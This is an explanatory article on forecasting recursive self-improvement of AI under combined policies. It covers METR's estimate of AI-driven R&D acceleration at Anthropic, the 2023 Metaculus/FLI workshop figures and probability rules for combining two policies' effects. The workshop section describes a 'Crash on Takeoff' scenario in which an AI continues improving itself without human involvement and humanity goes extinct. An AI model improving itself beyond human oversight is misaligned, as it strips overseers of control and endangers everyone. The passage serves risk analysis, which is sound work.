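# Combining AI Governance Interventions in Forecasts of Recursive Self-Improvement

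## What is being forecast, and under which policies

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems contribute to their own improvement, so that each gain helps to produce the next. An intervention is a policy meant to change the probability or timing of RSI, such as a rule about who may use a model or a ban on selling certain chips abroad. Governments may adopt several such policies at once, and forecasters sometimes estimate the chance of RSI under the combination. In 2023, a workshop held by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, produced numerical forecasts for one pair of policies. Readers can learn little from such forecasts unless they know which event the forecasters had in mind and exactly what the policies would forbid.

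### Four meanings of the term

In its most modest sense, recursive self-improvement means that a language model improves the software around it. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so developers wrap it in a program, called a scaffold, that keeps notes, runs code and sends the model new requests. If the model rewrites its scaffold, and the new scaffold makes it better at rewriting scaffolds, there is a loop, even though the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) never change. Anyone who can send requests to a capable model can try this without a research laboratory.

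In assisted research, people still choose the problems, while AI does a growing share of the coding, experiments and analysis. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this "weak recursion", meaning that a technology is a key input to better versions of itself, as when railways carried the rails for more railway. The essayist regards this as the normal pattern in the history of technology.

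Autonomous succession, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention, is a much stricter definition of RSI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses RSI in this sense. The Hyperdimensional essayist calls it "strong recursion" and sees almost no evidence of it in what the laboratories have disclosed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for the stage at which agents build and train models themselves, and treats it as possible but gives no date for it.

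Self-sustaining acceleration is a claim about the pace of progress, regardless of whether people or AIs do the work. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced a paper on whether the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Even if an AI built its successor alone, each generation could add less than the one before because good ideas had become harder to find. Progress could also keep accelerating while people approved every experiment.

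A forecast of RSI can be nearly certain or quite open, depending on the definition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that RSI had been the main driver of recent advances, and he defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI." RSI has already happened by that definition, so no future policy can make it less probable, but it has not happened by the Indian Express definition. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts "full RSI" less than a year away.

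### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasting whether AI will "double the pace of progress" requires a unit of progress. One is effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines by comparing an older, weaker model with a newer, stronger one. Growth in effective compute is the multiple of the older model's computing power that a team would have needed to reach the newer model's performance with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The other common unit is a benchmark index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale.

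The best evidence on assisted research uses such an index and comes from a single company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, computing power and the use of AI. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

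The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own earlier estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The estimate also depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4.

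METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it also thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. AI's share affects how much of the speed-up a policy on AI research could remove. If Anthropic's progress is running at 2.0 times the old rate, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI's help progress would run at about 1.2 times the old rate. If the true figure is 1.3, the same share makes AI's contribution only 0.24. These calculations rely on METR's guess and assume that the effects of AI and the other causes add rather than multiply.

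Employees gave far larger estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make an equally faster company. Interviewees told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, but they also described early signs of fully autonomous contributions. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the finding.

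Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

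The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the most specific doubt. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that Mythos, one of the Anthropic models on the index, came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that wasn't redacted. He may well be right, but readers cannot see the rest of the evidence to check. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

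The Hyperdimensional essay points out that training is only one use of compute. Anthropic's models use inference compute (the computing power a finished model uses when it works) to write code, design experiments and generate synthetic data, and every leading developer has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. This doesn't change METR's finding about training compute, but it suggests that AI's contribution depends on an input that developers can buy and a government could limit.

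METR also says it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It might instead have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently risen again. A doubling is best read as METR's judgement about one company and one class of tasks, with 1.4 still a reasonable alternative. Even 1.4 would exceed what some specialists had expected, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who according to thezvi had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

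Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to yield two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company reported that it had not reached this threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A few days before METR's two reports came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch report on the filing, adds that Anthropic had not yet identified any current model as having crossed it. According to Rodriguez, a later filing declares the threshold crossed, based on both the current pace of progress and the models Anthropic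 expects next. McCandlish promised a fuller analysis from the company within weeks of METR's report. Until it appears, outsiders have the filings and METR's judgement. METR's evaluations of publicly available models support that judgement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

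### The policies

Four kinds of intervention recur in these forecasts. An access restriction limits who or what may use a hosted model. A company runs a hosted model on its own machines and lets others query it through an interface for programs (an API). The 2023 workshop's example is a set of "API restrictions" that would stop language models from calling their own interfaces. A model export control limits the release or transfer of the model itself. The workshop's version would ban anyone in the United States from open-sourcing a language model above a stated level of capability.

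A chip export control limits the sale of AI hardware abroad. For example, a government might require a licence before a manufacturer ships its fastest AI processors to a foreign data centre. A compute limit caps how much computation a developer may use, wherever the chips are. It might set a maximum number of operations for any one training run.

The workshop used the name "LLM export controls" for a ban on openly releasing the weights of large language models (LLMs), which anyone, in the United States or abroad, can download once a developer posts them. The ban would not have restricted chip exports, which most readers will think of when they see "export controls" in a discussion of AI. A forecast made for the ban is therefore not an estimate of what chip controls would do.

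How much each of these policies matters depends on what RSI means. A law that stops hosted models from calling themselves would break a hobbyist's scaffold that improves itself by repeatedly querying a commercial model, so it could sharply reduce the chance of scaffold improvement. If the law covered only the interfaces sold to customers, it would barely affect Anthropic's researchers, because the speed-up that METR measured came from unreleased models inside the company. A ban on open release would also miss those models. A ceiling on training runs could slow the arrival of a successor model, but it would not affect the hobbyist's scaffold, because the scaffold doesn't train a model.

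### Conditional probability and the four-cell table

A forecast under a policy is a conditional probability: the probability of one event given that another holds. Forecasters write it with a vertical bar, and the definition is

P(RSI | policy) = P(RSI and policy) / P(policy).

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of autonomous succession by a fixed date. She gives a 20% chance that the government adopts an access restriction but no model export control, and a 6% chance that it does so and RSI still arrives. Her conditional probability of RSI given that policy is 6/20, or 30%. This figure applies only to futures in which the policy exists and does not measure how likely the policy is.

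With two policies there are four possible combinations, and a four-cell table has one conditional probability for each. Here the same forecaster has filled in three cells:

| | No model export control | Model export control |
|---|---|---|
| No access restriction | 40% | 32% |
| Access restriction | 30% | ? |

The probability of RSI with both policies in force can't be calculated from the other probabilities alone. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and RSI arrives in 40 of them when neither policy is in force. The access restriction alone prevents it in 10 of the 40, and the model export control alone prevents it in 8. If those 8 futures are all among the 10, the model export control adds nothing to the access restriction, and the probability of RSI under both policies is 30%. If the two groups don't overlap, the policies together prevent RSI in 18 futures, and the probability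 is 22%.

The joint probability could also be much lower. In some of the remaining 22 futures, developers may have two ways to reach RSI, one through hosted models and one through open ones, so if one is closed they use the other. Only both policies together prevent RSI in those futures. If there are 12 of them, the joint probability falls to 10%. All three answers are consistent with every number in the table, yet the highest is three times the lowest. The joint probability could also exceed 30%, unless the forecaster assumes that adding the second policy never makes RSI more likely.

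The wording of a single-policy question can make even the cells that look settled ambiguous. "How likely is RSI if the government adopts an access restriction?" doesn't specify whether the model export control is also in place. A forecaster who thinks the export control will accompany the restriction half the time will average the two cells in the bottom row of the table. If her probability of RSI is 30% under the restriction alone and 10% under both policies, she will answer 20%, even though her views match the table. Someone who took that 20% as her forecast for the access restriction alone would attribute part of the export control's effect to the restriction.

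## The 2023 workshop forecast and its missing numbers

The 2023 forecast by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the same ambiguity. It includes the probability of RSI given API restrictions, without specifying whether model export controls are also in force. Depending on how the participants understood that condition, export controls either add little to API restrictions or account for most of their combined effect.

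### How the workshop worked

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 16 May 2023) reports that about 20 people took part in the two-day workshop. Some were Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus recruits for their past accuracy. The others were experts on AI or AI policy from several organisations, which Aldred doesn't name.

Metaculus staff and FLI's policy team began by writing four scenarios for 2030, which differ in how suddenly AI advances and how far companies and countries cooperate. In "The Pause Perdures", society decides to hold AI at roughly the level of GPT-4 or its successor. In "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental organisation controls the only superintelligent system. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand more and more decisions to them, and by 2030 the human population is falling.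 In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses an AI system for human-assisted RSI in 2028, RSI continues without human involvement a year later, and humanity goes extinct.

The experts listed developments that could push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers worked with them to rank the list. For the top twenty or so, they looked for US policies and agreements between AI companies that might make a difference, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster then answered the questions, many of which asked for the probability of an outcome, such as RSI, with and without a particular policy.

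Every published figure is a median, and on average only five or six people answered each question. With five answers, the median is the third-highest, so one person's change of mind can move it by several points. Aldred warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change them. FLI, the host, had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, so it was not neutral. Nothing in the write-up suggests that this skewed the answers, but outsiders cannot check without the participants' names or individual forecasts.

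### The published figures

A few weeks before the workshop, programmers released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two programs that let a language model pursue a goal over many steps. The participants' software forecasts were about such systems, which Aldred calls "agentized" LLMs. In these forecasts, RSI means that a system improves its own "wrapper", or scaffold. This is a far weaker form of RSI than the one in "Crash on Takeoff".

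The participants gave four probabilities for it:

| Policies in force | Probability of RSI through wrappers |
|---|---|
| No API restrictions | 90% |
| API restrictions | 67% |
| One or neither of API restrictions and model export controls | 90% |
| Both API restrictions and model export controls | 60% |

The forecasters also gave a 7% chance that API restrictions would be in place by 2027, and a 5% chance that both API restrictions and model export controls would be. Metaculus did not publish a probability that the United States would adopt model export controls without API restrictions, or a probability of RSI if it did.

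Aldred also didn't attach a date to RSI or say how large an improvement would count. The scenarios describe 2030, so the forecasts may run to that year, but the write-up doesn't confirm it. The 90% forecast means little without a deadline, because the probability depends heavily on the date. On 3 May 2023, a Metaculus user opened a public question on almost the same event with a deadline of 1 July that year. *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (NMorrison, 2023) recorded a community forecast of 1% from 226 forecasters and resolved as "No". That 1% may partly reflect how little time was left when the last forecasts came in, so it doesn't show that the public disagreed with the workshop.

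The threshold matters as much. If any useful edit to a wrapper counted as RSI, a hobbyist with a downloaded model could achieve it in an afternoon, and it would be hard to see how two American laws could cut the probability to 60%. The participants presumably had a more demanding threshold in mind, but they may not all have had the same one.

These forecasts date from spring 2023 and are now useful mainly as a worked example. For example, participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and open models have since surpassed GPT-4. A forecaster who knew this would probably give different answers about a ban on open release.

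### Why 67% and 90% can both be right

The table at first appears to give two different probabilities of RSI for the same situation. The probability is 67% with API restrictions in force and 90% with "one or neither" of the two policies, but API restrictions without export controls fit both descriptions.

It doesn't, because both figures are averages over several situations. Suppose a forecaster agrees with all the workshop's medians and considers 10,000 equally likely futures. The United States adopts API restrictions in 700 of them. In 500 of those 700, it also adopts model export controls, which leaves 200 with API restrictions alone.

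RSI arrives in 67% of the 700 futures with API restrictions, which is 469. It arrives in 60% of the 500 futures with both policies, which is 300. The remaining 169 cases must all fall among the 200 futures with API restrictions alone, and 169 out of 200 is 84.5%. In symbols, with x for the probability of RSI under API restrictions alone,

0.67 = (5/7)(0.60) + (2/7)x, so x = 0.845.

In this reconstruction, API restrictions alone lower the probability of RSI by 5.5 percentage points, from about 90% to 84.5%. Adding export controls lowers it by another 24.5 points, to 60%. The 67% figure for futures with API restrictions is lower than 84.5% only because most of those futures also have export controls.

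The reconstruction should also reproduce the 90% for "one or neither". Of the 9,500 such futures, 9,300 have no API restrictions, and RSI arrives in 90% of those, or 8,370. It also arrives in 169 of the futures with only API restrictions, which brings the total to 8,539. That is 89.9% of 9,500, which rounds to the published 90%.

This check is easy to pass, however. So few of the 9,500 futures have API restrictions alone that the average would still be 88% even if RSI never happened in any of them. The agreement shows that the published numbers are consistent with one another, but it is hardly evidence for 84.5% in particular.

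### How fragile the 84.5% is

The reconstructed figure depends heavily on the adoption forecasts. Under API restrictions the probability of RSI is 67%, which is 7 points above the 60% for both policies. Only the futures without export controls can raise the average above 60%, and they make up two-sevenths of the total. They must therefore lie 7 ÷ (2/7), or 24.5, points above it. The smaller their share, the further above 60% they have to be:

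| Probability that both policies are adopted | Share of API-restriction futures without export controls | Implied probability of RSI under API restrictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4/7 | 72% |
| 4% | 3/7 | 76% |
| 5% | 2/7 | 84.5% |
| 6% | 1/7 | 109% |

If joint adoption were 6%, only 100 futures would have API restrictions alone, and RSI would have to arrive in 109 of them, which is impossible. A forecaster who gave 6% and kept the other three numbers would be contradicting herself.

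The implied figure is sensitive to both rounding and the RSI forecasts. If the median for joint adoption had been 5.4% before being rounded to 5%, the implied figure would be just under 91%, and API restrictions alone would appear to do nothing. Raising the 67% RSI forecast to 68% raises the implied figure by 3.5 points, and five or six people at a two-day workshop probably couldn't tell 67% from 68%.

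A further difficulty is that the published numbers are medians. The equation holds for the beliefs of one consistent person, but the medians of several consistent people need not satisfy it. Here are three imaginary forecasters, each of whom obeys the rules of probability perfectly:

| | API restrictions adopted | Both adopted | RSI given API restrictions | RSI given both | RSI given API restrictions alone |
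|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 4% | 2% | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Forecaster B | 7% | 5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 10% | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 7% | 5% | 67% | 60% | 74% |

The medians in the first four columns are the workshop's numbers. Putting them into the equation gives an 84.5% chance of RSI with API restrictions alone, but this group's median forecast is 74%, and none of the three gave more than 80%. The real participants may have disagreed less than these three do, but Aldred gives no individual forecasts or ranges for these questions.

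The published figures imply 84.5% if one person held all of them exactly and took the question about API restrictions literally, but no one at the workshop is known to have believed that number.

### What the participants may have meant

In the calculation, "given API restrictions" covers every future with that policy, with or without export controls. This is the correct interpretation in probability theory. It also fits the other half of the question, because "API restrictions" and "no API restrictions" then cover every possible future.

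But people often don't answer conditional questions that way. Someone who is asked how likely RSI would be if the government restricted APIs may picture the world she expects, add the restriction, and think about what would change. If the participants did this, 67% is their estimate for API restrictions alone. It isn't an average, and it doesn't depend on the adoption forecasts.

The two interpretations give quite different tables:

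| Policies in force | If 67% covers all futures with API restrictions | If 67% means API restrictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 90% | about 90% |
| API restrictions alone | 84.5% | 67% |
| Model export controls alone | not reported | not reported |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

If 67% is the probability of RSI with API restrictions alone, the restrictions reduce it by 23 points, and adding export controls reduces it by only 7 more. The published 90% for "one or neither" doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because using 67% for the futures with API restrictions alone gives an average of 89.5% over the 9,500 futures, which also rounds to 90%.

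A legislator would draw different conclusions from the two columns. If 84.5% is right, a law restricting APIs achieves little without a ban on open release. If 67% is right, the API law achieves most of the reduction by itself, and the ban adds a modest amount that may not justify the burden on open-source developers.

The 67% figure more likely refers to API restrictions alone. The literal interpretation requires each participant to average over futures with and without export controls. Few people do this unprompted, and Aldred mentions no instruction to do so. The literal interpretation also gives a sensible answer only if the adoption forecasts fell in a narrow range, which would be something of a coincidence.

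Still, a participant could reasonably have meant the literal answer, expecting people who lost access to hosted models to switch to open ones. API restrictions alone would then accomplish little. Aldred says that model export controls might hamstring open-source efforts to build and spread powerful AI, so the participants had the subject in mind. The five or six participants may even have split between the two readings, in which case the median would mix answers to two different questions.

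### The unreported cell

Under either interpretation, the workshop's four-cell table has no figure for model export controls alone. Aldred still argues that raising the chance of an export control policy could also have a considerable impact for anyone worried about self-improving agents, because the probability of RSI falls from 90% to 60% when both policies are in force.

However, the 30 points are the combined effect of both policies. When API restrictions are already in place, export controls contribute either 24.5 or 7 of those points. The effect of export controls without API restrictions is unknown, and that situation is more likely, because the participants gave API restrictions only a 7% chance.

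The published figures don't include the probability of RSI under export controls alone, and they are compatible with very different values for it. The participants may have thought that export controls alone would leave the probability at 90%, because anyone who couldn't download a powerful model would use a hosted one. Export controls would then help only in combination with API restrictions. Or they may have thought that export controls alone would lower it to 60%, in which case adding API restrictions would make no further difference. The published figures therefore can't show whether the two policies interact.

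The 90% for "no API restrictions" is an average over futures with export controls alone and futures with neither policy, so how much it narrows the range depends on how common export controls alone would be. If they occurred in 200 of the 10,000 futures, the 90% would barely constrain the probability of RSI under export controls alone. Even if RSI never arrived in those 200, a 92% probability under neither policy would keep the average at 90%. If export controls alone occurred in 2,000 futures, the 90% would constrain that probability much more. Even if RSI arrived in all 7,300 futures with neither policy, 1,070 of the 8,370 RSI cases would have to come from the 2,000 with export controls alone, so the probability of RSI in those futures would have to be at least 53.5%.

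How common bans on open release would be depends largely on how strict they are, and Aldred doesn't give the capability level above which the ban would apply. Public forecasts on related policies vary widely with the policies' strictness. In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, forecasters at one point gave an 89% chance that the United States would deny transfers to at least some entities, but only 3% to a complete ban with secret licences or no new ones. In Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, the community forecast from 74 forecasters gave a 75% chance of any such control before 2026. These policies differ from the workshop's ban on open release, since a country could restrict transfers to a few foreign companies while its own developers kept releasing models openly. But the spread from 3% to 89% suggests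 that two participants with different capability levels in mind could have given very different answers about adoption, and probably about RSI too.

### The follow-up workshops

Further workshops might have filled the gap. Aldred wrote that Metaculus planned more for a project called AI Pathways, starting in June 2023, and hoped that they would be more directly useful for policy decisions. No results from them seem to have appeared. Neither the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) nor its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) mentions AI Pathways or Metaculus. This is only weak evidence that the later workshops never took place, because the 2023 report also omits the workshop that did.

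The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, later published a separate scenario project also called "AI Pathways", which can confuse anyone searching for the workshop's results. It describes two possible futures for AI by 2035. The project doesn't continue the 2023 workshop, although Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, contributed to it and Metaculus hosted forecasting questions on its milestones.

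Metaculus continued to ask the public about AI policy, and in August 2023 it opened *Regulation of AI* (2023), a series of 42 questions on the US government's near-term options. Most of the public questions that resemble the workshop's are only about whether a policy will be adopted. For example, the workshop had given a 15% chance of restrictions on compute capacity by 2027. The day after the date on Aldred's write-up, Metaculus opened *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), on whether the United States would, before 2026, limit the total computing capacity that people or companies may have. The forecast later fell to 0.1%.

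One public question does compare outcomes with and without a policy. In Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 12 forecasters estimated that AI systems would be able to develop AI software by July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and by April 2027 if it didn't, a difference of about 15 months. The question covers one policy, so it has two cells instead of four. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked against a real outcome, because the United States did not restrict compute before 2026 and Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed it would.

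## Rules for combining two effects

The workshop published no forecast for model export controls alone, but readers can calculate what it would have been if the participants expected the two policies not to interact. This calculation has several reasonable answers. Epidemiologists face the same problem with causes of disease, as do pharmacologists with combinations of drugs.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses the standard example of smoking and asbestos. In its figures, the risk of lung cancer is 0.11% for people exposed to neither, 0.95% for those who only smoke, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.5% for those exposed to both. The 4.5% looks like strong synergy if the effects are expected to add, but it is lower than expected if they are expected to multiply. Adding the two extra risks to the starting risk gives 1.5%. Smoking alone multiplies the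 risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone multiplies it by 6.1, so multiplying the starting risk by both gives 5.8%.

The same thing happens with any two policies that work. Let p be the probability of RSI under neither policy, and let a and b be the reductions that each policy achieves alone. If the reductions add, the probability under both policies is p − a − b. If each policy instead multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, the result is

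(p − a)(p − b)/p = p − a − b + ab/p.

The two answers differ by ab/p, which is zero only if one of the policies does nothing. Two effective policies therefore always interact on at least one scale, so saying that they "interact" means little more than that both have an effect. "Independent" has no meaning until the forecaster chooses a combination rule, a formula that predicts the effect of both policies together from the effect of each alone.

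Four rules are in common use. The four-cell table from the first section shows how they differ. It gives the probability of RSI as 40% with neither policy, 30% with the access restriction alone and 32% with the model export control alone.

### Adding percentage points

On the additive rule, the access restriction removes 10 points and the export control removes 8, so both remove 18 and leave 22%:

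P(both) = P(first alone) + P(second alone) − P(neither).

This is right if each policy prevents RSI in a different set of futures. It is also right if the futures in which either policy alone would be enough happen to be as common as those that need both.

The additive rule fails when the policies are strong. If one policy cuts a 40% chance of RSI by 25 percentage points and another cuts it by 20, the rule gives a probability of −5%. The rule double-counts futures in which each policy would prevent RSI on its own, so it overstates the combined effect unless the two policies together also prevent RSI in enough futures where neither would alone.

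### Multiplying risk ratios

A risk ratio is the probability of RSI with a policy divided by the probability without it. The risk ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, for the access restriction and 32/40, or 0.8, for the export control. Multiplying 40% by both ratios gives 24%.

Risk ratios multiply when RSI requires several steps and each policy obstructs a different one. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. Neither exposure affects the other's stage. Together they raise the risk of disease from 0.01% to 0.10%, the tenfold increase given by multiplying their risk ratios of 2 and 5. The additive rule gives only 0.06%, so the exposures appear to interact on the additive scale.

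Pharmacologists call the same rule Bliss independence, after Chester Bliss. He proposed that if two drugs act independently, the share of cells that survive both is the product of the shares that survive each. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two cancer drugs that each hold a tumour to 40% of its normal growth. Together they should hold it to 16%, and growth below that counts as synergy.

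The risk-ratio rule can give probabilities above 100% when policies raise the chance of RSI. If that chance is 60% and two policies would each raise it by half, the rule predicts a 135% chance with both. The rule also gives a different answer if the forecaster applies it to the chance of no RSI. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps drew attention to this asymmetry in 1958, when she asked whether doctors should count the living or the dead.

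### Multiplying the chances of avoiding RSI

In the example, the chance of avoiding RSI is 60% under neither policy, 70% under the access restriction and 68% under the export control. The policies multiply it by 70/60 and 68/60, which gives 79.3% under both and leaves a 20.7% chance of RSI. In general,

1 − P(both) = (1 − P(first alone)) × (1 − P(second alone)) / (1 − P(neither)).

This rule suits a world with several separate routes to RSI, any of which is enough to produce it. The world avoids RSI only if every route fails, so the probability of avoiding it is the product of the routes' probabilities of failure. Computer scientists call this a "noisy-OR" model. According to *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), the model requires each cause to have some probability of being sufficient by itself that doesn't depend on which other causes are present. The model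 can also include a base rate for unlisted causes.

Suppose hosted models have a 40% chance of failing to produce RSI, and open models have a 25% chance. The chance that both fail is 10%, so the probability of RSI is 90%. API restrictions raise the chance that hosted models fail to 62%, and export controls raise the chance that open models fail to 64.5%. API restrictions alone then lower the probability of RSI to 84.5%, export controls alone lower it to about 74%, and the two together lower it to 60%.

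The routes in this example are independent, yet the joint reduction of 30 points exceeds the sum of the separate reductions, about 21, because obstructing one route achieves little while the other is still likely to succeed. A forecaster will therefore find synergy when measuring in percentage points, but not when multiplying the chances of avoiding RSI.

The noisy-OR rule fails most easily when RSI is nearly certain. If two policies each lower the probability of RSI from 90% to 60%, each multiplies the 10% chance of avoiding it by four, so the rule gives a 160% chance of avoiding it with both. The rule can also mislead when the routes to RSI share an obstacle, such as a shortage of good ideas, because those routes tend to fail together. Even in medicine, where the model is popular, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) treats it only as a good approximation.

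### Multiplying odds ratios

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 40% chance equals odds of 0.667. Applied alone, one policy lowers the odds to 0.429 and the other lowers them to 0.471. Each policy's odds ratio is its new odds divided by the old, which gives 0.643 and 0.706. Multiplying 0.667 by both ratios gives odds of 0.303, or a probability of 23.2%.

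This rule never gives a probability below 0% or above 100%, and it gives the same answer whether the forecaster counts futures with RSI or without it. Standard statistical software also produces odds ratios automatically. VanderWeele and Knol suspect this is why researchers usually report interaction on a multiplicative scale, without thinking about which scale they need.

A causal explanation for the rule is harder to find. Odds ratios multiply exactly when two pieces of evidence bear independently on the same question, such as two symptoms of a disease. But a policy is supposed to change whether RSI happens, and no obvious mechanism would make it divide the odds by a fixed number. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) proves that beliefs about which patients respond to a treatment can't justify a constant odds ratio unless every other measure is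 constant too.

Averaging over scenarios can also change an odds ratio that is the same in every scenario. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. A policy lowers the probability of RSI from 90% to 50% if progress is fast, and from 50% to 10% if it is slow. It divides the odds by nine in both cases. On average, the probability falls from 70% to 30%, which divides the odds by only 5.4. A forecaster unsure of the pace would therefore report a weaker effect than she expects at either pace. Percentage points don't have this problem, because the policy lowers the probability by 40 points in each case and by 40 on average.

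### What the rules imply for the workshop

A forecaster who knows the probability of RSI under neither policy, under API restrictions alone and under both can use each rule to work out what the probability under export controls alone would be if the policies didn't interact. In the Metaculus workshop's figures, the probability is about 90% under neither policy and 60% under both. Under API restrictions alone, it is 84.5% if the published 67% covers every future with API restrictions, and 67% if it covers only those without export controls.

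| Combination rule | Export controls alone, if API restrictions alone give 84.5% | Export controls alone, if API restrictions alone give 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point reductions add | 65.5% | 83% |
| Risk ratios multiply | 64% | 81% |
| Odds ratios multiply | 71% | 87% |
| Chances of avoiding RSI multiply | 74% | 88% |

If the participants' real forecast for export controls alone was higher than the value in the table, they expected synergy, because export controls alone would lower the probability less than the rule requires and the combination would have to make up the difference. A lower forecast would mean they expected redundancy. Epidemiologists usually study exposures that raise risk, so they call a joint probability above the prediction synergy. For policies that lower risk, the same result indicates redundancy, so anyone who borrows an epidemiological formula has to reverse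 the sign.

The choice of rule matters most in the first column, where the answers range from 64% to 74%. A forecast of 70% for export controls alone would count as synergy under the first two rules and redundancy under the others. The spread is wide because the baseline is high. The additive and noisy-OR predictions for both policies differ by the product of the two reductions divided by the chance of avoiding RSI under neither policy. With reductions of 10 and 8 points, the difference is 1.3 points when the chance of avoiding RSI is 60%, and 8 points when it is 10%.

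But the meaning of the 67% matters more than the choice of rule, because moving from one column to the other changes every answer by 14 to 18 points. If the participants thought export controls alone would leave a 78% chance of RSI, all four rules would show synergy in the first column and redundancy in the second. One more question at the workshop would have settled which meaning the participants intended, which a more sophisticated statistical method can't do.

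The second column also leaves little room for synergy. Unless export controls make RSI more likely, the probability under them can't exceed 90%, and the no-interaction values are already between 81% and 88%. Under the noisy-OR rule, export controls that lowered the probability by as little as 3 points would be partly redundant with API restrictions. The first column leaves much more room for synergy because its no-interaction values are 16 to 26 points below 90%.

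A forecaster can also ask whether there are futures in which RSI happens under either policy alone but not under both together. VanderWeele and Knol give tests for the equivalent pattern in disease. If neither policy ever causes RSI that would otherwise not have happened, a joint reduction larger than the sum of the separate reductions proves that such futures exist. In the workshop's case, the joint reduction is large enough if the forecast for export controls alone is above 65.5% in the first column or 83% in the second.

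A stricter test drops the assumption that the policies never backfire. The world avoids RSI in 40% of futures under both policies and, in the first column, in 15.5% under API restrictions alone. If it avoids RSI in less than 24.5% under export controls alone, the two single-policy shares add up to less than 40%, so in some futures the world must avoid RSI only when both policies are in place. To meet this test, the forecast of RSI under export controls alone would have to be above 75.5% in the first column, or above 93% in the second.

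Passing either test doesn't show that one policy changes how the other works. Two policies that block independent routes can also pass, because in some futures both routes would have succeeded and the government had to block both.

### Choosing a scale

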